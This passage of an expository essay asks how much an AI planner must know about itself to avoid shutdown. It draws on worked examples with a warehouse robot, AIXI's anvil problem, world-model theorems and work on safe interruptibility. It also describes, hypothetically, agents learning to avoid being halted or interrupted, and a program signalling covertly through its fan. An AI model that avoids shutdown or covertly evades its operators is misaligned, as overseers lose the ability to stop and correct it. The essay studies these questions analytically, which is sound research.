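2. **A transition after which no reward comes.** Some action in the model can lead to a state where nothing more counts towards the planner's aim.
3. **A link between that transition and an object described in the world.** The planner connects the transition with, for example, the robot that a maintenance record calls Unit 7.
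4. **Its makers, hardware and training.** The planner knows who built it, how they trained it, which machine runs it and what they intend to do with it.

None of these has to take the form of a thought about "I", whichever side is right in the philosophers' dispute about such thoughts.

### A corridor with a beam

In a made-up example, a warehouse robot has to deliver a parcel worth 1 on arrival. The short route takes 4 steps and passes through a light beam that halts the robot half the time. The detour takes 8 steps and avoids the beam. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the detour is worth 0.95^8, or 0.66, and the short route is worth half of 0.95^4, or 0.41.

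| What the planner has | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that contains the halt | 0.41 | 0.66 | Detour |
| A model that lacks the halt | 0.81 | 0.66 | Through the beam |
| A record that the beam halts Unit 7 half the time, and credence p that it is Unit 7 | 0.81 × (1 − p/2) | 0.66 | Detour if p is above about 0.37 |

The planner in the first row has only the first two items on the list. Its model includes a terminal state called "halted", which yields no reward. Nothing in the program marks this state as the end of the planner, so an engineer could rename it "pit" or "state 31" and the planner would still take the detour. The program has no concept of "me", and the robot appears in the model only as a position in the corridor. A move in the model corresponds to a real move because the program is connected to the wheels, as with the label R in Cappelen and Dever's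 robot Robbie.

The planner in the second row has the same aim and searches just as well, but it walks into the beam because its model of the corridor is missing a transition. Even if it also had a file stating that it is a robot and that robots can stop working, it would still walk into the beam unless the file led it to add that transition.

The first planner avoids the halt only because it leaves the parcel undelivered. Suppose that whenever the beam stops the robot, a colleague picks up the parcel and delivers it 12 steps after the start. The short route is then worth half of 0.81 plus half of 0.54, or about 0.68, so the planner takes the short route through the beam, even though it represents its own halt as accurately as before. This assumes that its aim is the delivery itself. A planner that maximises the reward signal it receives gets nothing after a halt, whoever delivers the parcel,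 so it still takes the detour.

The planner in the third row has to locate itself. It has read that the beam halts Unit 7 half the time, and we assume the beam is harmless to other robots. If its credence that it is Unit 7 is p, it estimates its chance of being halted as p/2. The two routes are equally good when 0.95^4 × (1 − p/2) = 0.95^8, which gives p = 2 × (1 − 0.95^4), or about 0.37. If it knows only that it is one of three robots, each equally likely, its credence is 0.33 and it walks through the beam. If it can rule out one of the other two, its credence rises to 0.5 and it takes the detour.

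The planner weighs risks, so it can act on a suspicion about which robot it is. The credence it needs depends on what is at stake. If the beam always halted Unit 7, a credence of 0.19 that it is Unit 7 would be enough, and the planner would take the detour even if it were equally likely to be any of five robots. Perry's examples, by contrast, make self-location look like a sudden discovery.

The first planner's builders may have written the halt into its model, or the planner may have learned about it from other robots' logs. It can't easily learn about the halt from its own experience, because after a halt it has no next step in which to learn, unless somebody restarts the robot. This problem is worst for a planner that has no other way to learn.

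### AIXI and the anvil

In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal planner that starts with almost no information about its world and has unlimited computing power. At every step AIXI outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that take in its actions and print percepts. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI drops every program that would have printed something different from what it has actually received. To judge a possible course of events, it adds up the weights of the programs that would produce it:

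weight of the percepts, given the actions = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that print those percepts in response to those actions

It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can finish this calculation, but researchers use AIXI as a theoretical standard. Its hypotheses are all programs and AIXI is not, so none of them contains an exact copy of AIXI.

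*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such a planner to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach him. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' doctrine that the mind is separate from matter. AIXI plans as if nothing in its environment could overwrite its policy.

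This assumption leads to the anvil problem. Suppose a computer could run AIXI, and that this computer is inside a robot that AIXI controls, with an anvil within reach. If the robot drops the anvil on itself, the computation ends. But AIXI has no hypothesis in which its computation is destroyed, because in every hypothesis its actions come from outside the world. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even with a sensor pointed at the chips that store AIXI's memories, AIXI could learn to predict the sensor's readings and still be confident that damage to its body would never corrupt those memories.

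The essay discusses Hutter's suggested remedy, in which a person watches AIXI and controls its rewards. When the robot begins to lift the anvil, the person lowers the reward, and AIXI learns not to lift anvils. This might well work for anvils, provided the person intervenes before one falls. But AIXI would learn only that lifting anvils leads to low rewards, which would not protect it from a vat of acid unless the training had also covered acid or something AIXI treats as similar.

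A commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* made a more basic objection. AIXI's hypotheses include all programs, so if a program can reason about itself as a physical thing, that idea must already be among them. The objection is partly right. A fairly short program could simulate a room of several robots and print what one robot's camera sees. If crushed robots send no more pictures, the program stops printing once an anvil lands on that robot. AIXI could come to favour this program by watching anvils fall on the other robots, because a program that exempted one robot would have to be longer.

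Such a program needs a rule about which robot's camera supplies AIXI's percepts. This rule is the link to an object in the world from the list above, known in the discussion of the essay as a bridge hypothesis. The commenter asked where a bridge hypothesis encodes that one end of the bridge has a "self". AIXI can avoid the anvil without that being encoded, as long as the program predicts that the percepts and rewards stop when this robot is under the anvil.

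This kind of bridge does not cover damage after which percepts keep arriving. If heat changes some bits in the memory chips, AIXI's record of the past may be wrong from then on, or the way it chooses actions may change. None of its hypotheses describes such an event. AIXI could predict that the camera will go dark, but not that it will itself misremember what the camera showed yesterday.

AIXI's defenders also point out that no one can learn about a fatal mistake in advance by trial and error, and that people avoided falling rocks long before they knew what brains do. This is a fair defence against the charge that AIXI is unusually stupid. It also shows that a planner can avoid destruction without understanding how it thinks, if it can connect what happens to others with what would happen to the body it controls.

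### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI can already represent its own end because its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, which looks like a technical defect. Mathematicians call such a set of probabilities a semimeasure. The shortfall arises because some of the programs AIXI uses to predict percepts print a few and then stop, or compute forever without printing another. No general method can weed these programs out, because no program can decide in every case whether another will ever finish.

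Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die:

chance of death at this step = 1 − the sum of the probabilities of all possible percepts

Death here means that no more percepts arrive. AIXI can't act after that, because it chooses each action in response to the latest percept.

Martin and colleagues then compare this with the more familiar approach of including a state that the agent can't leave. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second environment in which the missing part becomes the chance of a special "death percept", which repeats forever with reward 0. They prove that every policy has the same value in both environments, because missing probability adds nothing to an expected value, just as a reward of 0 adds nothing. In the beam example, a model that gives only a total probability of 1/2 to all percepts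 after the beam values the short route at 0.41, as does the model with the "halted" state. They conclude that "an agent does not need to encode an explicit representation of death" to reason about it effectively. A model can therefore use missing probability to represent a transition after which no reward comes, without including a state for it.

In standard reinforcement learning, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. With a semimeasure it can, because the reward after death stays at 0 while the others shift. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above 0, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore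 changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

Subtracting 1 from every reward in the beam example shows how large the effect can be. The robot now receives −1 at every step forever, except for a 0 when it delivers the parcel. The detour is worth −18.34. If the robot reaches the beam on its second step, the short route is worth −9.57, because half the time the penalties stop there. The planner therefore goes through the beam, and if it survives, it does best to turn round and go through again. If the model instead has an explicit "halted" state whose reward is also lowered to −1, the short route is worth −18.59 and the planner takes the detour.

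An agent can therefore represent its own end without trying to prevent it. The same is true in the power-seeking theorem, but the theorem's count depends on swapping rewards between shutdown and other states. In a semimeasure, death always has the value 0, so that count doesn't apply, and whether the agent seeks or avoids death depends on the reward scale the engineer chooses.

Martin and colleagues suggest that developers could use a preference for death as a tripwire. An agent with this preference would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of making itself more intelligent. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a considerable design problem. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* later proposed systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that people remove after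 the system has completed its tasks. Such an agent needs the same information as one that avoids shutdown. If it has read only that a certain switch turns off Unit 7, it has no reason to press the switch until it works out that it is Unit 7.

An agent that must learn about its environment faces a further difficulty. Suppose the planner thinks it equally likely that the beam halts it half the time and that the beam is harmless. The short route is then worth 0.61, so the planner takes the detour. Then somebody pushes the robot through the beam and it survives. Survival is twice as likely if the beam is harmless as if it is dangerous, so the planner's credence that the beam is dangerous falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The short route is now worth 0.68, and next time the planner walks through without being pushed.

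Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for AIXI. Each risk that AIXI survives shifts its belief from the true, risky environment towards a version in which it can't die. On the path it actually follows, its estimate of its chance of death tends to zero, however risky the environment is. They call this an observation selection effect, because AIXI could learn that its environment is deadly only by dying, and then it could no longer learn anything. An engineer who had watched the robot's one lucky crossing would have updated by the same amount. But if she kept watching more robots, she would also see some of them stop, whereas no robot can observe its own halt.

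The reverse happens to an agent that avoids the danger. In another of the paper's examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it is never falsely reassured by surviving, and it keeps believing that a jump might kill it. A mistaken belief could persist in the same way. If the beam were harmless, a planner that began with a credence of 1/2 and always took the detour would never find out. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the general problem, which is that AIXI doesn't explore enough, so its initial bias can last indefinitely.

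Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating the missing probability as total ignorance is as natural as treating it as death. On this reading, a hypothesis that stops after ten percepts makes no prediction about the eleventh, rather than predicting that there won't be one. They calculate expected values under such ignorance using the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. They recover AIXI's standard values as a special case, but some ways of assigning value to death have no counterpart in this approach.

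The two readings can lead to different choices. A cautious planner might assume the worst about whatever its model leaves open. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case has the same value as death, so the planner takes the detour. In the version with rewards lowered by 1, the worst case is a penalty of −1 at every step, so the cautious planner still takes the detour, but a planner that counts the gap as death walks into the beam. We therefore can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a planner has a hypothesis about its own end or just doesn't know what would happen.

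### Putting the planner inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. No fixed boundary separates her from her environment. She is smaller than it, is made of the same kind of parts, and can think about and alter herself. They call an agent like Emmy an embedded agent. Their survey mostly lists things about her that nobody yet knows how to formalise.

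To model her environment in every detail, Emmy would have to model herself in every detail, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can't contain a complete model of itself. This is a serious problem for theories of ideal learning, many of which assume that the true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. It is much less of a problem for avoiding shutdown, because the self-model of the planner that takes the detour consists only of a position in a corridor and a transition to a state with no reward.

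Detailed self-knowledge can also interfere with planning. Suppose a planner has studied its own code and is certain that it will take the detour. It tries to work out how likely a delivery is, given that it goes through the beam. The usual formula divides the probability of both events by the probability of going through the beam. Since the planner is certain that it won't go through the beam, this comes to 0/0.

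An agent that reasons logically about its own choices can also end up taking the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10, and that gets whatever it takes. It searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". If this statement had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The second half of the statement would then be true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" clause is false. The agent can prove all of this, so it can prove that if the statement has a proof, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable, so an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

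A planner that reasoned like this about the corridor could prove that the detour leads nowhere, just because the planner goes through the beam. The planner in the table avoids this mistake because it knows less about itself. It treats its choice as open and calculates what would follow from each option. More self-knowledge is therefore not always better, and a theory of embedded agents has to explain how an agent can know its own code and still compare its options sensibly.

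The most direct way to put AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence that follows one set of rules. Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness failures calls this variant joint AIXI. People had often assumed that it would fail, but nobody had analysed it in much detail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on about the simplest environment possible, in which each percept repeats the preceding action. They show that for some sequences of actions the predictor never fully learns this rule, and its confidence that the next percept will be a copy keeps falling short of certainty by at least a fixed margin.

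This result is limited because the actions that cause the trouble form a sequence that no program could generate, and Wyeth and Hutter choose it as an adversary would. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence by its own choices, so they leave open whether it would behave well in practice. They also prove that rescaling the predictor's probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in every deterministic environment that keeps supplying percepts. But if the missing probability was the planner's estimate of its own death, rescaling sets that estimate to zero, and the designers would have to add death back as an explicit percept.

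Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult an oracle, which answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With the oracle, AIXI is no more complex than the things it reasons about, so a hypothesis can contain an agent just like it. The main limitation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power. It can reason about another agent like itself, but it isn't clear how it would treat an upgrade that made it faster. The same seems true of losing half its processors.

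In the most extreme model, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Something in the world could overwrite the agent, as the anvil problem requires. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, since it assumes so little about the agent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of self-prediction further, mainly to explain how agents can cooperate. Its agents hold hypotheses about whole universes, each describing both the environment and the agent's own behaviour, so evidence about one can be evidence about the other. For example, a universe in which one short program drives several robots has a shorter description than one in which each robot has its own program. The agent therefore starts out giving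 some extra weight to the idea that similar agents behave similarly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When two identical copies play this game, such an agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

The planner in the corridor doesn't need to predict itself, since the beam stops the robot whatever anybody expects of it. Self-prediction becomes useful when someone who makes predictions controls the off switch. If an operator halts any robot that she expects to take the short route, a planner that must keep working to reach its goal has to model what she expects, and therefore how its own behaviour looks from outside. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually predict each other accurately, provided the true universe is among their hypotheses. They also construct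 a very large class of hypotheses for which this condition holds. However, these agents' predictions about themselves cover only their actions, and a planner could predict all its own actions without representing where its processor is.

### Which shutdown is the model about?

Suppose an engineer runs the first planner on a laptop, in a simulated warehouse. It calculates 0.41 for the beam and 0.66 for the detour, so it steers the robot around the beam. When she closes the lid, the planner stops. Nothing in its model represents the lid, so we can't infer from its avoidance of the beam whether it would have tried to keep the laptop open.

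In the 2019 discussion under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes distinguished what a running program does in "Algorithm Land", where variables change and lists get sorted, from what it does in the "Real World", where transistors switch on and off. Both always happen at once, but the connection between them is fairly arbitrary. For example, a brilliant chess move is a major event in Algorithm Land but a negligible pattern of electricity in the Real World. A chess program may plan many moves ahead to protect its king, but it can't plan to protect its power supply because it has no model of the Real World.

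The simulated halt and the closed lid happen in these two places. If the engineer connects the same program to a real robot in a real warehouse, and the model fits the building, the detour avoids a real halt. The code is the same, but its outputs now go to a real robot and its model now describes a real building. Even then, the planner may run on a server in the basement, which keeps running when the beam stops the robot's wheels. Switching off that server is another kind of shutdown, which the model doesn't include because it only covers the robot and its surroundings in the warehouse.

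Byrnes's definition of self-awareness does not quite follow this line. He counts a traditional reinforcement learning agent as self-aware because its model flags certain events as its own actions. By that standard, the planner on the laptop is self-aware, since it distinguishes its own moves from everything else that happens in the simulation. Yet later in the same discussion, Byrnes says that planning through real-world causes also seems to require knowledge of how things in Algorithm Land relate to things in the Real World. The planner on the laptop has the flag without that knowledge. (He was proposing a type of AI system that would have neither, as a safety measure.)

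A critic in the same discussion objected that the separation exists only in our models. He cited the anvil problem and *Embedded Agency*, and imagined a program that learned to vary the speed of its computer's fan to send a signal to a nearby phone. Byrnes had agreed from the start that everything in Algorithm Land also happens in the Real World. They disagreed about whether programs without a model of the Real World could have dangerous effects there. Such programs might cause them by accident, or because something selected for those effects, but neither would show that the program had planned them.

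Byrnes's later post, *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, states the contrast in terms of the consequences of a single processing step. Some consequences lie within the intended algorithm, and would be the same if the computer ran in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean with all its data encrypted. Others go through the outside world, for example when the computer's heat or noise causes somebody to do something. Every step has some outside consequences, but they need not explain why the step is there. In Byrnes's example, a butterfly in Mexico may contribute to a tornado in Kansas, but that isn't why it flaps its wings. He therefore asks whether any of a step's outside consequences are part of the reason the step is there.

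The same test applies to the laptop. Each step of the planner's search is there to help compare routes. If the search makes the fan so loud that the engineer shuts the lid, the noise causes a shutdown but plays no role in the calculation. To avoid that shutdown by planning, the program would need a model in which this laptop can stop and some of the program's own outputs affect whether it does. If it learned about the laptop from a description, it would also have to recognize that the computation described is the one choosing its outputs, which is the Unit 7 problem with a running program in place of a robot.

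Knowledge of its makers and hardware can help a planner tell whether a shutdown threatens its aim. Suppose it reads that the servers in rack 12 will go off on Friday, before it has finished its work. The notice can affect its plans only if it has some credence that it runs on rack 12, which facts about its own hardware can supply. But if the operators will copy the program and its memory to rack 13 on Thursday, the work will continue despite the shutdown. A planner that knew only which rack it was on might try to prevent a shutdown that did not threaten its aim.

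## How much must a system know about the world?

The robot that steers round the light beam has a model of its corridor because its builders gave it one. Other machines learn directly which actions work, without anything that looks like a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour needs no inner copy of it. If he was right, a system could be very capable without any information about what any switch does.

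Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that supports the opposite conclusion. If an agent is reliably good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains the information needed to predict what its actions do. The range of goals is essential, because a lookup table that opens one door to get one reward can be the best policy in buildings with very different odds. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing about the building from it.

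People use the term "world model" loosely, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as an estimate of the probability of each next state, for every state and action, with a known limit on the error.

### Reading the odds from an agent's bets

The setting is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives a goal instead of rewards. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have. With δ = 0.1, it is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best policy.

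Suppose a robot works in a building with an unreliable goods lift. When it presses the button, the lift takes it to the top floor with probability 0.3 and to some other floor otherwise. An engineer wants to find out whether the robot's policy reflects this number, so she sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways:

- Flash a green light, then ride the lift ten times and reach the top floor at most k times.
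- Flash a red light, then ride the lift ten times and reach the top floor more than k times.

The robot can't influence where the lift goes, so its choice of light is a bet. With k = 2, the green bet wins with probability 0.38, and a robot that always takes the better bet flashes red. With k = 3, the green bet wins with probability 0.65, and the robot flashes green. The engineer sees the switch at 3, divides 3 by the ten rides and gets 0.3. This estimate usually won't be exact, but more rides make it more precise. Each ride counts as two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for where the lift then goes, and the light counts as one more, so ten rides make a goal of depth 21.

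A robot with a failure rate above zero may take the worse bet when the two are nearly equal, which blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues work out by how much. If the failure rate is at most δ for all goals of depth up to n, and P is the true probability of a transition, then:

error in the estimate of P ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For δ = 0.1, this gives the following limits on the error.

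| True probability | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model of the world in its policy if it can pursue deep enough goals. This is true even of an agent with only a tenth of the best policy's chance of success, as long as it maintains that ratio on those goals.

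Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. They make no claim about what the agent knows. In the lift example, the engineer, not the agent, does the arithmetic. A lookup table with an entry for every bet would pass the same test.

### How a competent agent can miss a rare shutdown

Now suppose the lift has a 0.01 chance of tripping the robot's emergency stop, and that a technician resets the robot afterwards. For n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.02 of the true value. That margin is twice the probability, so an estimate of zero is allowed. Richens and colleagues note that the relative error can become very large for rare transitions, and that an imperfect agent, or one that handles only goals of limited depth, need not learn all of them.

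A loose limit on the error doesn't prove that anything is missing, but we can check the bets directly. A goal of depth 50 leaves room for 24 rides. The chance of no emergency stop in 24 rides is 0.99^24, or 0.79, so a perfectly informed robot bets that there will be none. A robot whose model contains no emergency stop makes the same bet, so the engineer can't tell the two apart. The informed robot first bets on at least one stop at 69 rides, which takes a goal of depth 139.

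Some other goals would separate the two robots sooner. For example, if the task is to trip the emergency stop in the next step, the robot has to know which of its actions is most likely to do so. The theorem as stated assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, which includes goals like this one. But the proof uses only n goals, all of them bets like the engineer's, and few people would test a delivery robot on how well it can trip its own emergency stop.

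This ignorance usually does little harm. Overlooking a 0.01 risk loses about 1% of the value of a single ride, and the robot that chose between the beam and the detour only needs to know whether the beam halts it more than about 19% of the time. But small risks of shutdown become worth knowing about when plans are long. With a 0.01 risk on each ride, a robot has only an even chance of making 69 rides without a stop.

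Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent wandered at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what it had seen, and planned with that model. The extraction procedure, a simpler version of the one in the proof, used only the agents' choices. With goals of depth 10, the average error fell from 0.17 for the least experienced agents to 0.07 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 100, it fell from 0.16 to 0.03, and deeper goals hardly reduced it further. At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the procedure still recovered roughly the right probabilities on average.

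This is good evidence that the extraction works even on agents that break the rules. But every agent in the experiment had a model by design, so only the theorem supports the claim that a network trained without a model acquires one.

### One-step goals, coin flips and hidden states

The theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues separately examined myopic agents, which pursue only goals about the next state. They proved that an observer can't recover any part of the model from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect. A myopic agent only has to pick the action most likely to produce the desired state. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whatever the probabilities were. An observer therefore can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for any transition.

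This fits the power-seeking theorem rather well, since that theorem applies only to far-sighted agents. These agents have the most reason to avoid shutdown, and if they pursue enough different goals, their policies must contain a model of the world. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with a single distant goal, because it might have only a good lookup table for that goal.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomises and that it sees the full state. Cifuentes removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). If the agent can randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that flips a coin to choose between red and green always has at least half the best chance of winning, and its choices reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also looser. For δ = 0.1 and the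 24 rides that fit into a depth of 50, it is about 0.19 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.09 for a probability of 0.01.

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. As Cifuentes explains, the agent doesn't have to find its way around to achieve the goals in the proof. There is no time limit, so it can wander at random until it reaches the right place, and only its first choice, when it places its bet, requires intelligence. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can reach one without any sign that it has done so. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, and these were all the same, a perfect agent would need no information about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed counted. We can therefore learn little from the extension about a robot that has to find its own off switch in the dark.

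Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, in which the agent bets either that a transition will happen r times in a row or that it will fail to happen s times in a row. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original limit, but rare events remain hard to detect. For example, a bet on one emergency stop is more likely to win than a bet on a run of safe rides only if the run is at least 459 rides long.

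### When nobody resets the robot

Both proofs assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state. A permanent shutdown state violates this assumption. Neither paper applies this to shutdown, but the effect on the engineer's bets is easy to work out.

If the emergency stop is permanent, it can happen only on the last ride in a series of ten, because the robot can't finish the series after an earlier stop. The robot wins the bet on no stops if all ten rides are safe, and the bet on at least one stop if nine safe rides are followed by a stop. Both bets need the first nine rides to be safe, so the better choice depends only on whether a single ride is more likely to be safe or to end in a stop. The engineer learns whether the risk is above or below one half, and she learns nothing more by adding rides.

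This is a gap in the proof, but a different bet shows that a competent agent can't ignore permanent shutdown. Suppose the building also has a machine that tosses a fair coin, and the engineer offers the robot a choice between one toss, which has to come up heads, and m safe rides in a row. If the risk of shutdown is 0.01 per ride, an informed robot switches to the coin when m reaches 69, while a robot that treats the lift as harmless never switches. An agent that is good at goals like this must therefore have the risk in its policy. The engineer's original bets would show only that the risk was below one half.

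### Knowledge only where the competence is

Assuming that an agent has the same maximum failure rate on every goal is also very demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a deterministic agent looks only at the current state and is less than perfect, it can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 once goals can be arbitrarily deep. Small shortfalls can multiply. If a robot completes a step 99% as often as the best policy does, and a goal requires 69 such steps in a row, the robot's chance of success is only about half that of the best policy.

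Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They give the agent goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition, and certify the transition if the agent's choices are consistent with a low failure rate. For certified transitions, their bound on the error is tighter than the earlier one. With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.04 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.013 for a probability of 0.01, so the error for the rare event can still exceed the event's probability. However, to certify a transition, the examiner must already have its true probability or a good estimate of it.

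One experiment put an agent with an incomplete model in a maze of 625 cells. The agent took a nearly optimal route to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification.

Outside the certified transitions, an observer can draw badly wrong conclusions from an agent's behaviour. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does poorly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. They make no claim about the agent's own model there, because poor performance might come from a bad model or from bad planning with a good one.

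So even if we know a system is excellent at its job, we can infer only that its policy reflects the parts of the world the job depends on, which may not include the off switch.

### Strategic awareness

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) specifies which part of the world a system must know about. He confines his argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research and persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, which means they make and carry out plans based on models of the world. They also have strategic awareness. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), his definition of strategic awareness requires the models used in planning to represent "with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power over humans"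 and over the real-world environment.

Carlsmith includes planning and strategic awareness because, without them, arguments about how useful power is would have no bearing on what a system does. A system meets these conditions if it behaves enough like a planner with a model that we can predict its behaviour on that basis, whatever form its representations take. An implicit model could therefore qualify, but only if it guides the system's choices in this way, which Richens and colleagues don't guarantee.

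A chess program can learn a lot that is relevant to power in the abstract. Pawns never move backwards, so some choices are irreversible. Checkmate ends the game, some positions leave a player many more good moves than others, and an opponent resists. But the program can't learn several parts of strategic awareness from the board: that people run it and can stop it, what they would do if it resisted, what money or extra computers would let it do, and whether its moves affect anything besides the game.

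No amount of practice at chess can fill these gaps. Suppose two laboratories train chess programs on identical games, but one deletes every program that loses to last year's version and the other keeps them all. If the programs receive only positions and results, then for any goal about the board, the same policy is best in both laboratories. Skill at chess therefore can't carry information about which laboratory a program is in. The deletions may still affect which programs survive, but that would be selection. An environment for proving theorems has the same gaps. It might contain a formal theorem about shutdown states, but whether a proof step is valid doesn't depend on who controls the system's power supply.

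This limits what the environment can teach, but a system may have learned from other sources. A language model that plays chess has also been trained on text about companies, coups and power cuts. Zhu notes that this training text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, and suggests that language models may acquire implicit models of the world from it. Some jobs also require this knowledge. A system that runs a company has to predict what customers, suppliers and managers will do, and what a larger budget would allow. If Lu and colleagues' results carry over even roughly to this setting, a system can't do the job well over long periods without a fairly good model of how people control resources.

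In a later essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith expects smarter-than-human planners to have this kind of understanding by default. He also thinks systems that lack it could probably do a great deal of useful intellectual work. A system that has it might still never consider seizing power, because its search for plans might not turn up that option.

Strategic awareness can also concern only other agents. A historian of coups may know accurately what generals gain by seizing the radio station without ever considering seizing one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* lists situational awareness as a separate precondition.

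## Can a system avoid shutdown without knowing anything about itself?

Bacteria survive antibiotics without representing the drug, death or themselves. Suppose one cell in a million has a mutation that makes it pump the drug out. If the mutants double in number every hour while the number of other cells halves, the ratio of mutants to other cells quadruples each hour. After ten hours, mutants make up about half the population.

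A system can come to avoid shutdown without knowing anything about itself if there is variation, a score that improves when the system keeps running, and a way to keep whatever scored well. In biological evolution, mutation supplies the variation, the score is the number of descendants, and the copying of genes keeps what scored well. A machine's score usually measures something other than survival, such as parcels delivered, but continued running still improves that score because a halted machine can't deliver parcels.

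### What a table of numbers can learn

Suppose the warehouse robot has no model of its corridor, only a table with one number for each move from each square. Each number estimates the discounted reward that follows the move. While the light beam is off, the table gives 0.814 for the short route and 0.663 for the detour. Then somebody turns the beam on. After each run, the learning rule shifts the number for the chosen route a tenth of the way towards the reward from that run. A halted run gets no reward, so the first halt lowers the short route to 0.733. A second halt in a row lowers it to 0.660, and the robot switches to the detour.

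The table doesn't record that anything halted. The numbers would be the same if a thief had taken the parcel on those two runs. Somebody has to restart the robot after each halt. If the beam also destroyed the table, selection would have to work on a population of robots, as it does with bacteria.

### Which learners come to avoid interruption?

Some learners, but not all, learn to avoid being interrupted by their operators. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the job, its expected reward for outdoor work is only about 0.5, so it learns to stay inside. The operators would prefer it to learn the job as if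 they never stepped in. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them.

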